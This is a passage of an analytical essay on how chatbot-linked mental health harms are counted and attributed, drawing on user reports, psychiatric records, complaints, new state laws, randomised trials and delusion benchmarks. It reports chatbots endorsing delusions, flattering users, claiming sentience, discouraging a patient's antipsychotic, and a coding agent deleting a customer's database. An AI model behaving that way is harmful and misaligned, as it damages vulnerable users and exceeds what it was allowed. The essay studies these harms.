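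We would need to know which use came first to count reversals. The form for affected people let them describe how they had started and when the conversation changed, but the researchers did not code or report the order. Someone coded for both work and companionship may have started with either one or done both from the first day.

First-hand respondents had typically used the chatbot for 12 months, and their symptoms had typically lasted three months. These figures suggest several months of apparently harmless use, but only weakly, because 59 people reported how long they had used the chatbot and only 17 reported how long their symptoms had lasted. Even for those 17, the chatbot may not have been helping during the months without symptoms.

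### What relatives notice and what they miss

The two groups gave very different pictures:

| Coded as present | First-hand reports (95) | Second-hand reports (90) |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% |
| Loss of insight | 22.1% | 60.0% |
| Relationship breakdown | 18.9% | 47.8% |
| Belief that the AI was conscious | 16.8% | 45.6% |
| Admission to hospital | 20.0% | 22.2% |
| Chatbot encouraged harm | 21.1% | 1.1% |
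| Earlier psychiatric diagnosis | 54.7% | 8.9% (not asked) |

Part of the gap in reported isolation comes from the forms, because people mention a problem more often when asked about it. Relatives were asked directly whether the person had withdrawn from real relationships, and they could also tick "isolation" in a list of harms. They were also asked directly whether the person had described the AI as conscious or alive.

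I would still expect a gap if the forms had been identical.

Someone who talks to a chatbot for ten hours a day may not feel alone, but their spouse notices the missed dinners and may report isolation that the user would not. Reports of relationship breakdown have a similar explanation, since the person filling in the form is often the user's partner.

Loss of insight is different because the relatives' form didn't include a question about it, although it had boxes for psychosis and delusions. The gap here follows largely from what the term means, since a man who is certain that he has discovered a new physics doesn't fill in a form about chatbot harm. If he fills it in after he stops believing this, he may describe the belief without saying how completely it had convinced him. All eight reports of recovery were first-hand, and symptoms were ongoing in 26.7% of second-hand reports but only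 6.3% of first-hand ones.

Morrin and colleagues add that relatives may report more severe or more conspicuous cases. That may well be right, but the hospital admission rates give it little support. Users and relatives can both report a hospital stay without judging anyone's state of mind, and the rates in the two groups differ by only two percentage points. With 19 admissions in one group and 20 in the other, the study could easily have missed a real difference. The two sets of reports also presumably describe different people. The researchers had no names, so they couldn't match a user's account with a relative's, and 12 of the 13 minors were in the first-hand group.

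Relatives know much less about the conversations than users do. Only one second-hand report was coded as showing that the chatbot had encouraged harm, compared with 20 first-hand ones. Relatives may also not know that the chatbot was helpful for the first six months, for example with a tax return, and researchers need that history to study reversals. There will probably be no second-hand report about a person who lives alone or has cut off everyone who might have written one.

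### What clinicians write down

Clinicians can examine the patient and look for other causes. Søren Dinesen Østergaard's group at Aarhus University searched the psychiatric records of 53,974 patients in central Denmark, covering September 2022 to June 2025. They looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 variants and misspellings generated with ChatGPT. Among more than 10 million notes, 181 notes on 126 patients contained one of the terms. Two researchers read them and judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of the patients. Delusions were the main problem for 11 of these, suicidality or self-harm for six and eating disorders for five.

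The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that might help their mental health, such as learning about their illness, and 20 who used them for practical tasks. Staff have more reason to record a delusion than help with an email, so these numbers don't show that harm is more common than benefit.

The study has a denominator, but not the one we need. Thirty-eight of 53,974 is 0.07%, which happens to match OpenAI's weekly figure for possible signs of psychosis or mania. The match means nothing. Many of the Danish patients may never have used a chatbot, and staff didn't routinely ask. If *u* is the share of patients who used one and *c* is the share of harmful cases that staff wrote down in searchable words, the rate of harm among users is

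38 ÷ (53,974 × *u* × *c*)

assuming that all 38 cases are real. If half the patients used chatbots and staff recorded half the cases, the rate is about 0.3%. If a fifth used them and staff recorded one case in twenty, it is about 7%. Nothing in the study shows which is closer.

Aarhus University's *New research* quotes Østergaard calling the cases "the tip of the iceberg". He also thinks part of the increase over time came from greater awareness among the staff who write the notes. Both possibilities make the trend hard to interpret.

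Keyword searches can also overcount cases. *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* used records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee up to April 2026. It found 73 patients with psychosis whose notes mentioned AI, but raters judged that only 28 of them had "AI psychosis". Another 17 had neutral interactions with AI, and the remaining 28 had delusions about AI but no evidence in their notes that they had used it.

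Of the 28 patients with "AI psychosis", 60.7% were in a first psychotic episode, significantly more than in the other two groups. People may be more vulnerable early in an illness. Clinicians may also ask more about a patient's recent life when the illness is new, and so hear about chatbot use more often.

#### Why psychiatrists disagree

John Torous, a psychiatrist at a Boston hospital, expected a wave of patients with AI psychosis after reading about it in the news, but the wave "never came", according to Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026). But Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* reports that more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists described their experiences to the New York Times, most of which were negative. One psychologist at Vanderbilt reported seven patients in a year whose delusions had escalated after long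 conversations with AI. A forensic psychiatrist in California had evaluated about 30 people facing violent felony charges, and chatbot use had intensified the delusions of two.

These accounts are consistent with each other. If chatbots played a part in the illness of 1 in 200 patients, a psychiatrist who saw 150 patients a year would have a 47% chance of seeing no such case that year. Colleagues who specialise in psychosis might see several and would have more to tell a reporter.

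A single well-described case can record contributing factors that a survey might miss. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* concluded that the chatbot was one of several interacting factors and not the primary cause. A patient or relative filling in a form about chatbots might have left out the drugs. But even careful clinicians may be unable to tell a new illness from the worsening of an old one, a difficulty that Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) raise in *You’re Not Crazy*, which presents the case of a 26-year-old with new-onset psychosis.

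Clinicians also depend on what patients tell them. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use language models, notes that some patients tell clinicians they use a chatbot but not what they have told it. Researchers at two California universities plan to compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. This comparison could fill part of the gap, at least for patients who agree to share their logs.

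### Complaints, lawsuits and incident lists

The sources so far are mostly about mental illness, so they would miss a case like Jason Lemkin's database. Consumer complaints to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) cover a wider range of problems. Gizmodo's *This Was Trauma by Simulation* describes 93 complaints about ChatGPT that the agency received over about a year. Some people reported mental health crises, while others couldn't cancel a subscription or had fallen for fake ChatGPT sites. Two had followed bad practical instructions. One person's puppy got sick after they followed feeding instructions, and the other person reported burning skin after following instructions for cleaning a washing machine.

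The last two resemble the everyday reversals that get little attention elsewhere. But 93 complaints about a product with hundreds of millions of users can't include every such case. Most people who get bad cleaning advice probably look up the manual instead of filing a complaint.

Lawsuits are better documented, since plaintiffs often quote their chats and OpenAI can dispute them. If a case reaches trial, both sides must also produce evidence. But lawyers take cases where the injury is severe and someone can pay. They won't take the case of a student who learned less algebra, so a count of lawsuits mostly reflects deaths, hospital stays and ruined finances.

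Incident databases depend heavily on what journalists cover, and one entry can represent any number of people. The AI Incident Database lists the deletion of Lemkin's data as one incident. The OECD's monitor also has a single entry for the entire Danish study, *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026). Its AI-generated summary begins with "54,000 Danish mental health patients", which is the number whose records the researchers searched. They thought a chatbot might have harmed 38 of them. The entry also includes the claim that chatbot use "directly led to" worse mental health, although the researchers stress that they have not shown a causal link.

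| Source | Who reports | Who checks it | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Line reports | Affected people, relatives, partners and friends | Raters interpret the text, but nobody verifies it | None |
| FTC complaints | Consumers | Usually nobody | None |
| Lawsuits | Plaintiffs and their lawyers | The defendant, then a court if there is a trial | None |
| AI Incident Database | People who submit incidents, often from the news | Editors, mainly against published reports | None |
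| Danish records | Psychiatric staff | Two researchers read the notes | 53,974 patients, but not the number who used a chatbot |

Adding the rows together could count the same case more than once. Brooks has been in the news, has sued OpenAI and works for the Human Line, so his three weeks with ChatGPT could appear in several rows. The Human Line removed the names from its reports, so nobody outside the group can tell how much the sources overlap.

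### Borrowing from drug safety

Drug regulators have worked with this kind of evidence for decades. Doctors, patients and manufacturers report suspected side effects without having to prove that the drug caused them. The regulator then looks for a *signal*, a pattern of reports that points to a possible harm and justifies a proper study. Morrin and colleagues describe their findings as "preliminary signal detection", which seems accurate.

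Regulators often don't know how many people took a drug, so they compare reports with other reports. One common measure is the *proportional reporting ratio*,

PRR = [*a* ÷ (*a* + *b*)] ÷ [*c* ÷ (*c* + *d*)]

where *a* is the number of reports about one product that mention a particular harm and *b* is the number that don't, while *c* and *d* are the same counts for all other products. In the Human Line data, 126 reports name ChatGPT and 59 don't. Suppose that 75 of the 126 and 27 of the 59 described delusions. (The total of 102 is real, but this split is invented.) The PRR would be 0.595 ÷ 0.458, or 1.3. Under a common rule of thumb, a ratio of 2 or more deserves a closer look.

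The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) shows whether delusions make up an unusually large share of complaints about ChatGPT, but not whether ChatGPT causes more delusions. A chatbot that doubled the rate of every kind of harm could still have a PRR of 1 for each.

#### Missing reports and sudden surges

A harm is reported only if someone notices it, connects it with the chatbot, knows where to report it and does so. If each step had a 50% chance of happening once the previous ones had, only one case in 16 would be reported. In a reversal, connecting the harm with the chatbot may be the hardest step, because the chatbot has been useful for months and isn't an obvious cause. A doctor who sees an unexpected rash can look up what the patient was prescribed, but has no similar list of the chatbots the patient uses.

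Publicity makes people more likely to report harm. Suppose 1,000 people are harmed every month and 1% of them report it, producing 10 reports. If a newspaper then runs a frightening story and the share who report rises to 4%, the next month brings 40 reports, although the number of people harmed hasn't changed. The Human Line began collecting reports less than two months after the Times published Eugene Torres's story, so all of its reports came after wide publicity. This is one reason to be cautious about the cluster of reported onsets in mid-2025.

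Regulators can still learn a lot from a handful of reports when a harm is very unusual, because few such cases would have occurred anyway. Divorce, depression and job loss are common, so reports of them are much harder to interpret. A belief that ChatGPT has become conscious and chosen the user for a mission is more distinctive, but it may only show what a delusion was about, not what caused it.

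#### Is ChatGPT riskier than other chatbots?

ChatGPT appears in 68.1% of the Human Line reports, which sounds damning. But if ChatGPT also accounted for 70% of all chatbot use, we would expect it to appear in about 70% of reports even if every chatbot were equally risky. (The 70% is an assumption for the sake of the example.) To compare the products, divide each one's share of reports by its share of use:

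(0.681 ÷ 0.70) ÷ (0.319 ÷ 0.30) ≈ 0.91

On this assumption, people reported ChatGPT slightly less often than other chatbots for the same amount of use. If ChatGPT had only 50% of use, the ratio would be about 2.1, and if it had 80%, about 0.5. The same 185 reports could make ChatGPT look twice as risky as its competitors or half as risky. A ratio near 1 wouldn't show that ChatGPT was safe, since all the chatbots could be harming people at the same high rate.

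It isn't clear whether "use" here should mean a share of users, messages or hours. These shares could differ, and hours may matter most if long conversations are the dangerous ones. The form may also have made people more likely to name ChatGPT. The relatives' version listed it first, followed by Replika, Character.AI and JanitorAI, while anyone reporting Claude or Gemini had to choose "other" and type the name. Relatives named ChatGPT in 78.9% of their reports and affected people named it in 57.9% of theirs, perhaps because some relatives call every chatbot ChatGPT.

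### What companies will have to report

Drug companies have to pass on reports of serious side effects. Some US states have begun to require figures from chatbot companies too, but mostly about one kind of crisis. California was the first, with *Senate Bill No. 243* (SB 243; California Legislature, 2025). The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026). From 1 July 2027, companies that run *companion chatbots* must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish data from the reports.

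A report must state how many times the company referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year. It must also describe how the company detects and responds to suicidal thoughts, and how it stops the chatbot from discussing suicide with users. The law allows "only the information listed", so the report can't include the number of users, which readers will have to get from another source to calculate a referral rate.

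Referral counts may also mislead people about which company is safer. Suppose two companies each have 1,000 users who mention suicide. One detects 900 of them and the other 300, and both refer everyone they detect. The second company will report a third as many referrals and could look safer, although it missed 700 people. A rise from one year to the next could mean that more users are in crisis, that there are more users, or that the software has improved.

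An earlier draft of the law would have required more disclosure. According to a California Legislature committee analysis, companies would have had to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot itself brought up the subject, and to undergo regular independent audits. None of these requirements is in the law that passed. The count of times the chatbot raised suicide would have been the most useful, because it measures what the product did.

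Whether the law covers an assistant depends on what the product can do. The law defines a companion chatbot as one that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, and it excludes bots used "only" for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical assistance. General-purpose models such as ChatGPT can qualify, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988* (2026), an analysis of a later bill. A reversal that began with a user opening ChatGPT to work on a spreadsheet could therefore still be covered. Replit's coding agent probably isn't covered, so reports under the law wouldn't include its deletion of a customer's database.

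Oregon and Washington passed similar laws in March 2026 that take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). Companies there must publish their figures online instead of sending them to a state agency. Miller Nash's *Oregon's New AI Companion Law* lists Oregon's requirements: the number of crisis referrals, the company's protocols, and how clinical best practice guides the chatbot when a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral.

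California went further for children on 10 September 2026, when the governor signed SB 1119, named Adam's Law after Adam Raine. His father had told Congress that ChatGPT began as a "homework helper". According to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*, the law requires companies to assess risks to children before they release a new or substantially changed companion chatbot, but excludes certain workplace and educational chatbots. It also requires independent child safety audits and annual risk assessments, according to Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws*. An audit can examine how a product behaves, which a count of referrals can't, but these audits are about children, and most people in the Human Line reports were adults.

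The yearly figures in all three states cover suicide and self-harm, but not delusions, lost jobs, broken marriages or bad medical advice. Brooks's weeks with ChatGPT would not have added a referral to the count unless he had also mentioned suicide or self-harm.

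## How can one tell whether the assistant caused the harm?

Even if the new state laws made companies count users' delusions as well as crisis referrals, the totals wouldn't show how many of those users a chatbot had harmed, because some would have become ill without one. To blame a chatbot for a particular illness, someone has to show that the person would have been better off without the chatbot.

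The cause of harm is sometimes easy to identify. Jason Lemkin's agent ran the command that deleted his database. The Turkish school trial assigned the plain chatbot to classes at random, so the chatbot probably explains those classes' lower exam scores. The cause is harder to identify in mental illness, because people also develop delusions without chatbots, and a delusion can make someone use a chatbot more.

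### Three explanations

| Explanation | What would have happened without the chatbot | Did the chatbot harm the person? |
|---|---|---|
| It caused the illness | The person would have stayed well | Yes |
| It worsened the illness | The illness would have been milder, shorter or later | Yes |
| Heavy use was a symptom | The person would have been just as ill | No |

The third explanation is plausible because someone who has stopped sleeping and suspects a hidden message has a reason to ask a chatbot about it and more waking hours in which to ask. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* notes that people in a first episode of psychosis often take delusional ideas to search engines early on, and chatbots can now replace those searches. A separate event, such as taking drugs, can also cause both the illness and the heavy use.

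The explanations can overlap. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a user's existing vulnerabilities interact with a chatbot's sycophancy and its tendency to make things up. If so, some delusions may require both the user's vulnerability and the chatbot's behavior, just as an allergic reaction requires both the allergy and the peanut. It would then make little sense to ask which was the real cause.

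People with early signs of illness also don't always become ill. The psychiatrist Kwame McKenzie, quoted in Știrile ProTV's *Cercetătorii trag un semnal de alarmă*, thinks people in the early stages of psychosis may be at greater risk from chatbots, but says many people with "pre-psychotic thinking" never develop psychosis. If a chatbot turns such a person's suspicion into a firm belief, it may have caused an illness the person would otherwise never have had.

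### Gruber's objection

Gruber objects to the Torres story because Torres was already taking pills and ketamine, and because Torres himself brought up the simulation. He concludes that ChatGPT "fed the delusions of an already unwell person".

These details are weaker evidence than he suggests. Millions of people take pills for sleep or anxiety and never lose touch with reality. The Times passage that Gruber quotes also reports that Torres had no history of mental illness that might cause such a break, according to him and his mother. Wondering whether the world is a simulation isn't a delusion either, and plenty of people do it for fun. The ketamine is a better argument, since it could have disturbed Torres's thinking with or without a chatbot. (Gruber assumes that Torres had a prescription for it, but the passage doesn't mention one.)

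Even if Torres was already unwell, ChatGPT could have harmed him by feeding his delusions. Someone who persuades a diabetic to stop taking insulin makes that person sicker without having caused the diabetes. The claim that Torres followed ChatGPT's advice about his medicines and his friends is narrower than "ChatGPT made him delusional" and much easier to check, because his chat log, his pharmacy's records and his friends' accounts could each provide evidence for part of it.

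Gruber is right about the stronger claim, though. One man's history can't show whether he would have had the same crisis that spring without a chatbot. To find out whether chatbots make people ill who would otherwise have stayed well, researchers need data on many people, including how often people become ill without using chatbots.

### How many users would become ill anyway

*International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17* (Jongsma, Turner and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 177 studies of adults aged 18 to 64. Pooling the suitable ones gave an estimated 26.6 new cases of psychotic disorder per 100,000 people a year (95% confidence interval 22.0 to 31.7).

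Suppose that a chatbot has 1.2 billion users, somewhat above the "more than a billion" that OpenAI reported for ChatGPT in September 2026. If the general rate applied to them, the number of first episodes each year would be

1,200,000,000 × 26.6 ÷ 100,000 ≈ 320,000

even if the chatbot had no effect at all. That is about 6,100 people a week. If everyone used the chatbot weekly, all of them would have talked to it within days of falling ill, and some of their relatives would understandably blame it.

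The true background figure could be quite different. Nearly four in five of the studies came from Europe, and their results varied widely. Chatbot users are probably younger than adults in general, and young people have higher rates of psychosis. *Change in incidence rates for psychosis in different ethnic groups* found 63.1 cases per 100,000 people a year in part of south London in 2010–12. At that rate, 1.2 billion users would have about 760,000 cases a year. The south London rate had risen by more than a quarter, from 49.4 about ten years earlier, before ChatGPT existed, so a rising rate today wouldn't be enough to show that chatbots were the cause.

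The calculation doesn't show that chatbots are harmless. If they raised the rate by 10%, about 32,000 more people would become ill each year. The total would be about 351,000, well within the 264,000 to 380,000 that the review's confidence interval allows for the background alone. A doubling would be much easier to notice, because clinics would see far more new patients wherever chatbots were popular. John Torous's report that the expected wave of patients never came is slight evidence against an effect that large, but an effect too small for any psychiatrist to notice could still harm tens of thousands of people.

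The background rate also covers only psychotic disorders. Many people in the Human Line's reports described other harms, such as a broken relationship or a lost job, and those have much higher background rates.

### When the harms began

If a change to a chatbot caused harm, more people should have become ill after it. Morrin and colleagues knew the month and year of onset for 86 of their 185 reports, and most of these fell between April and September 2025. They point out that in April OpenAI released its overly flattering GPT-4o update and gave ChatGPT access to users' past chats. They also say the cluster may simply reflect growing use.

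The timing fits the memory change better than the April update. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, so it can't easily explain a crisis that began in August, unless the person had started to deteriorate in April. The memory change stayed in place, as did a version of GPT-4o that was itself too flattering.

The timing of the reports could also have produced much of this cluster. The Human Line collected them between August 2025 and early February 2026. Someone who filled in the form in August could only describe a harm that had already begun, and people are probably more likely to report a recent crisis than one from 2023. Harms that began in the winter may not have been reported by February, because the person or their family hadn't yet recognised them. We would therefore expect a bulge in mid-2025 even if harms had begun at a constant rate.

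The Vanderbilt records have a similar problem. According to Kommersant's *Как прошло исследование о влиянии ИИ на психику* (2026), 85.7% of the documented interactions came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. But that period covers more than half the time between ChatGPT's launch and the end of the study, and far more people were using chatbots by then.

A better test would compare people who had the expanded memory with people who didn't. OpenAI gave free accounts a lighter version, so its records might allow a rough comparison. However, paying customers probably use ChatGPT more heavily.

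Raters thought that 44.9% of Morrin and colleagues' reports described a new mental illness and 11.4% the worsening of an existing one. It is hard to tell from these figures whether chatbots caused illnesses or worsened them, partly because the raters often disagreed about which illnesses were new (κ = 0.35). Relatives' reports were also coded as a new illness almost twice as often as first-hand ones (58.9% compared with 31.6%), but the form for relatives didn't ask about earlier diagnoses, so some of those illnesses may have been new only to the relative.

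### Whether people recover when they stop

Drug-safety investigators ask whether a side effect goes away when the patient stops taking the drug, and whether it returns if they start again. The same test could help show whether a chatbot caused harm, but a user who recovers after stopping may have recovered for other reasons.

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history. He had used AI at home and at work for several years, found it reliable and came to trust it, so his case starts like a reversal. After taking psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at an event, he slept about five hours over six nights and talked to ChatGPT at length. It told him he might be "at the frontier of human consciousness". It also gave him some sensible advice, such as getting enough sleep and not leaving his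 job without a plan.

Doctors admitted him to hospital, and his care plan included "no ChatGPT". He improved within two weeks, but he was also taking an antipsychotic and sleeping pills, and was no longer using drugs. The restriction stayed in place after he went home, yet doctors at a second hospital found him mildly manic at first. Losing access to ChatGPT evidently wasn't enough to cure him, which fits the doctors' view that ChatGPT wasn't the main cause.

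The report gives better evidence of a smaller harm, a delay in treatment. In the emergency department, the man refused the antipsychotic and said that a chatbot's advice had influenced him. The transcript shows ChatGPT discouraging him from taking it. He accepted the drug once admitted, so the delay was probably short, but the chatbot seems to have contributed to it, whatever caused the mania. *The Parallel Consultation* concludes that the evidence on AI-associated psychosis can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen it. That is a fair judgement of the evidence as a whole, but perhaps too strict for a refusal like this one, where the advice, the decision and the patient's stated reason are all on record.

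Another problem is that people may stop using a chatbot because they are already getting better. John Jacquez's case partly avoids this problem, because his doubts began after OpenAI replaced the model, which wasn't his choice. But he had received hospital treatment a few months earlier and was reading news stories about other users, so the new model may not be the only reason for them.

### Which came first

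A cause must come before its effect, so the order of events is sometimes enough to rule out an explanation. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who believed that online media were sending him coded messages about a "mission". Doctors diagnosed a first episode of psychosis and prescribed medication. He started spending most evenings alone with an AI chatbot only after that. The chatbot may have slowed his recovery, but this heavy use can't have caused an illness he already had.

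The order of events is less conclusive when the chatbot use came first. Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*, reports on a 13-year-old girl whose parents brought her to hospital with delusions of grandeur. They had found thousands of chatbot messages going back three months, including replies suggesting that she had supernatural powers. But she also had a low fever, cold symptoms and intermittent confusion, all of which had begun that week. An infection could therefore have set off the crisis, even though the chatbot use came first.

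Logs can also show other possible causes of the harm. Moore and colleagues describe one participant who discussed the hallucinogen DMT and misdiagnosed mental health conditions with the chatbot, as well as new discoveries in mathematics and physics. Someone who read only the messages about physics would miss the possible role of drugs or mental health.

For people who started with practical tasks, old chats may provide a useful baseline of how they wrote before anything went wrong. If two years of recipes and work emails read normally until a chatbot told the user he or she was a genius, it is less likely that the illness came first. Strange remarks in the months before that would make it more likely. Normal chats don't rule out an earlier illness, though, because psychosis often develops slowly and a person can hold a suspicion for a long time before typing it.

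Clinicians can weigh all this for each patient, as the Vanderbilt raters did with their 28 cases of "AI psychosis". Kommersant reports that they judged AI to have amplified already distorted ideas in 18 cases and to have been the subject of the delusion in six. In three cases they judged it a catalyst that set off symptoms in a previously healthy person, and in one a "co-author" of the delusion. If these judgements are right, AI worsens distorted thinking much more often than it causes it. But the raters worked from notes and couldn't know what would have happened without AI.

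According to Kommersant's *Исследователи в США описали влияние чат-ботов на развитие ИИ-психоза* (2026), the 28 patients had about as many hospital stays, suicide attempts and psychiatric prescriptions as the other patients. This is slight evidence against the idea that they were sicker to begin with, though a real difference could easily go undetected in such a small group.

### Trials of sustained use

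Randomised trials avoid the problem of whether the chatbot use or the harm came first, because chance decides who gets which chatbot. One of the largest is a study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice with personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice of topic.

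On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but also socialising slightly less. The study had no group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes. Participants also chose how long to chat, so the link between heavy use and worse outcomes isn't a randomised result. The main analysis compares the nine randomised groups after adjusting for time spent chatting. This adjustment can distort the comparison because the assigned version affected that time, which averaged 4.4 minutes a day with text and 6.2 with the expressive voice.

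Among people who spent longer with the chatbot, those assigned non-personal topics became more emotionally dependent on it than those who chose their own topics. This is evidence against the assumption that people become attached only when they discuss their feelings. But it is one of many comparisons in the paper, and it depends on usage time, which was not randomised.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) randomised the chatbot's personality more precisely, by adjusting the internal calculations of an open model, Llama 3.1. This produced five versions, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that acted very eager for a relationship. Over four weeks, 2,028 UK adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday. The study also randomised whether they discussed emotional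 topics or politics, and whether the chatbot could remember earlier sessions. A separate group of 1,506 people had one conversation each.

The friendlier versions had no measurable effect on emotional health compared with the colder ones (a difference of 0.00 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05). People who discussed emotional topics ended up 0.06 standard deviations worse than those who discussed politics, but no worse than people who had a single conversation. They may therefore have missed a small benefit rather than been harmed, though the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the month-long and single-conversation groups.

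Memory had no detectable effect on emotional or social health either, although participants clearly noticed the feature. This is some evidence against the idea that the 2025 memory change harmed ChatGPT users in general, but it doesn't rule out that the change caused delusions in rare cases.

The trial did find that a chatbot can change what people believe about it. After a month, people with the friendlier versions scored 11 points higher on whether AI seems conscious and 5 points higher on whether it really is. A single conversation had no clear effect on whether people believed AI really is conscious. Nearly half of the delusions in Morrin and colleagues' reports involved a conscious AI, so a chatbot's manner can push people towards one of the most common themes. But most participants still didn't think AI was conscious, and an average shift of a few points is far from a delusion.

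Kirk and colleagues also found that 23% of participants grew sadder about their sessions ending while liking the chatbot less, a pattern they call a signal of dependency. About a quarter of people would have shown this pattern if both measures had drifted up or down at random, so the 23% isn't alarming by itself. The randomised comparison is more informative. For every 23 people given a friendlier version instead of a colder one, about one more showed the pattern. For friendlier versions combined with emotional topics, it was one more for every 11.

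### Why these trials miss rare harms

An average can stay almost the same while a few people are badly harmed. If one participant in 1,000 got worse by three standard deviations and nobody else changed, the average would move by 0.003 standard deviations, far too little for Kirk and colleagues to detect.

Researchers could count serious crises instead, but they would need many more people. Suppose that a crisis happens to a share *p*₁ of people without the chatbot and *p*₂ with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

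*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

people. For a rise from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, *n* is about 23,500, or 47,000 people in total. That is more than 20 times the size of Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial.

First episodes of psychosis are rarer still. At 26.6 per 100,000 a year, a trial would need about 88,000 people per group, followed for a year, to detect a doubling. A four-week trial would need more than a million per group. Kirk and colleagues could have expected about 0.04 first episodes among their 2,028 participants, so it would take about 24 such trials to expect one. Even if no participant had a serious crisis, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 680.

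The trials also involved far less use than the worst cases. Fang and colleagues' participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day over a month, and the heaviest user averaged under 28. No ethics committee would let researchers assign people to use a chatbot for ten hours a day, as Allan Brooks did, so trials probably can't show whether such use makes people ill.

### What a court has to decide

A court has to decide what happened to one person, not whether chatbots raise the rate of psychosis. In an ordinary civil case, the plaintiff only has to show that their account is more likely than not to be true. In California, where Jacquez and Christian Faith Madison's family have sued, the plaintiff usually has to show that the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, but not that it was the only cause. Defendants are also generally responsible for making an existing illness worse, so an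 argument like Gruber's wouldn't by itself defeat a claim, though it could reduce the damages.

Statistics about a population often can't settle an individual case. If chatbots multiply the rate of an illness by *R*, the share of cases among users that wouldn't have happened without them is

(*R* − 1) ÷ *R*

assuming that chatbots add new cases and don't just bring some forward. If *R* is 1.1, scientists could be certain that chatbots cause tens of thousands of cases a year, yet the chance that a chatbot caused any particular user's illness would be only about 1 in 11. It passes 50% only when *R* is above 2. A plaintiff with a smaller *R* would need evidence about their own case, such as a log in which the chatbot advises them to stop a medicine and a pharmacy record showing that they did.

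With evidence like that, a plaintiff could win before any study has shown that chatbots make psychosis more common. A plaintiff whom ChatGPT did harm could lose on a legal point, such as whether ChatGPT is a product, and a settlement could leave causation undecided.

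## What would detect a reversal earlier?

Unlike a court looking back at one person's case, a developer that wants to prevent harm doesn't have to settle what caused it. If a chatbot keeps endorsing a user's increasingly strange beliefs, it should respond differently whether or not it started the problem. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) ran OpenAI's safety tools on ChatGPT's messages to Allan Brooks. The tools repeatedly flagged the messages, but by then a warning could no longer help Brooks.

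### Testing before release

The earliest opportunity comes before anyone uses a new model. *DelusionEval* tests models on chat logs from 18 people who experienced delusions and psychological harm. The researchers selected 677 passages of up to 20 messages, 589 of them unique. For each of the user's messages, the model under test received the real conversation up to that point and wrote a reply. GPT-5.1 then graded the reply for one of 16 behaviours. The table shows three of these for some of the models:

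| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Presented itself as sentient | Discouraged self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 45.4% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 13.9% | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 27.3% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 50.2% | 37.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 66.2% | 37.4% |
| Original replies | 85.4% | 81.1% | 28.0% |

Every model's improvement over the original chatbots on delusions and sentience is weak evidence of progress, because the researchers had picked passages in which the original chatbot showed these behaviours. Almost any second attempt would look better. GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies, yet it endorsed delusions less than half as often when it answered the same messages again. Comparing GPT-5.4 with GPT-4o's second attempt is fairer and still shows a large improvement. The last column counts every reply in passages where the user had expressed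 suicidal thoughts, so even a good chatbot might not reach 100%.

GPT-4 Turbo endorsed delusions in 18.5% of its replies, a lower rate than the newer GPT-4o, so a developer can't assume that an upgrade is safer. Checking is cheap, since running and grading the test cost between $34 and $228 per model.

Short passages can make a model look safer than it is. When the researchers gave GPT-5.4 another 350 earlier messages from the same conversations, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. A replay also can't show how the user would have reacted to a better reply, because each new test goes back to the original conversation.

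The testing framework SIM-VAIL avoids this limitation by simulating the user too. Weilnhammer and colleagues published it in Nature Medicine in August 2026. According to the University of Oxford, they ran 810 conversations between nine models and 30 simulated users. Each simulated user combined a vulnerability, such as mania, with an aim, such as getting the chatbot to agree. *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns*, in Becker's Behavioral Health, reports that conversations lasted at most ten turns and that the risk grew as they went on, most sharply with simulated mania and psychosis. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest scores for concerning behaviour and Grok 4 the highest.

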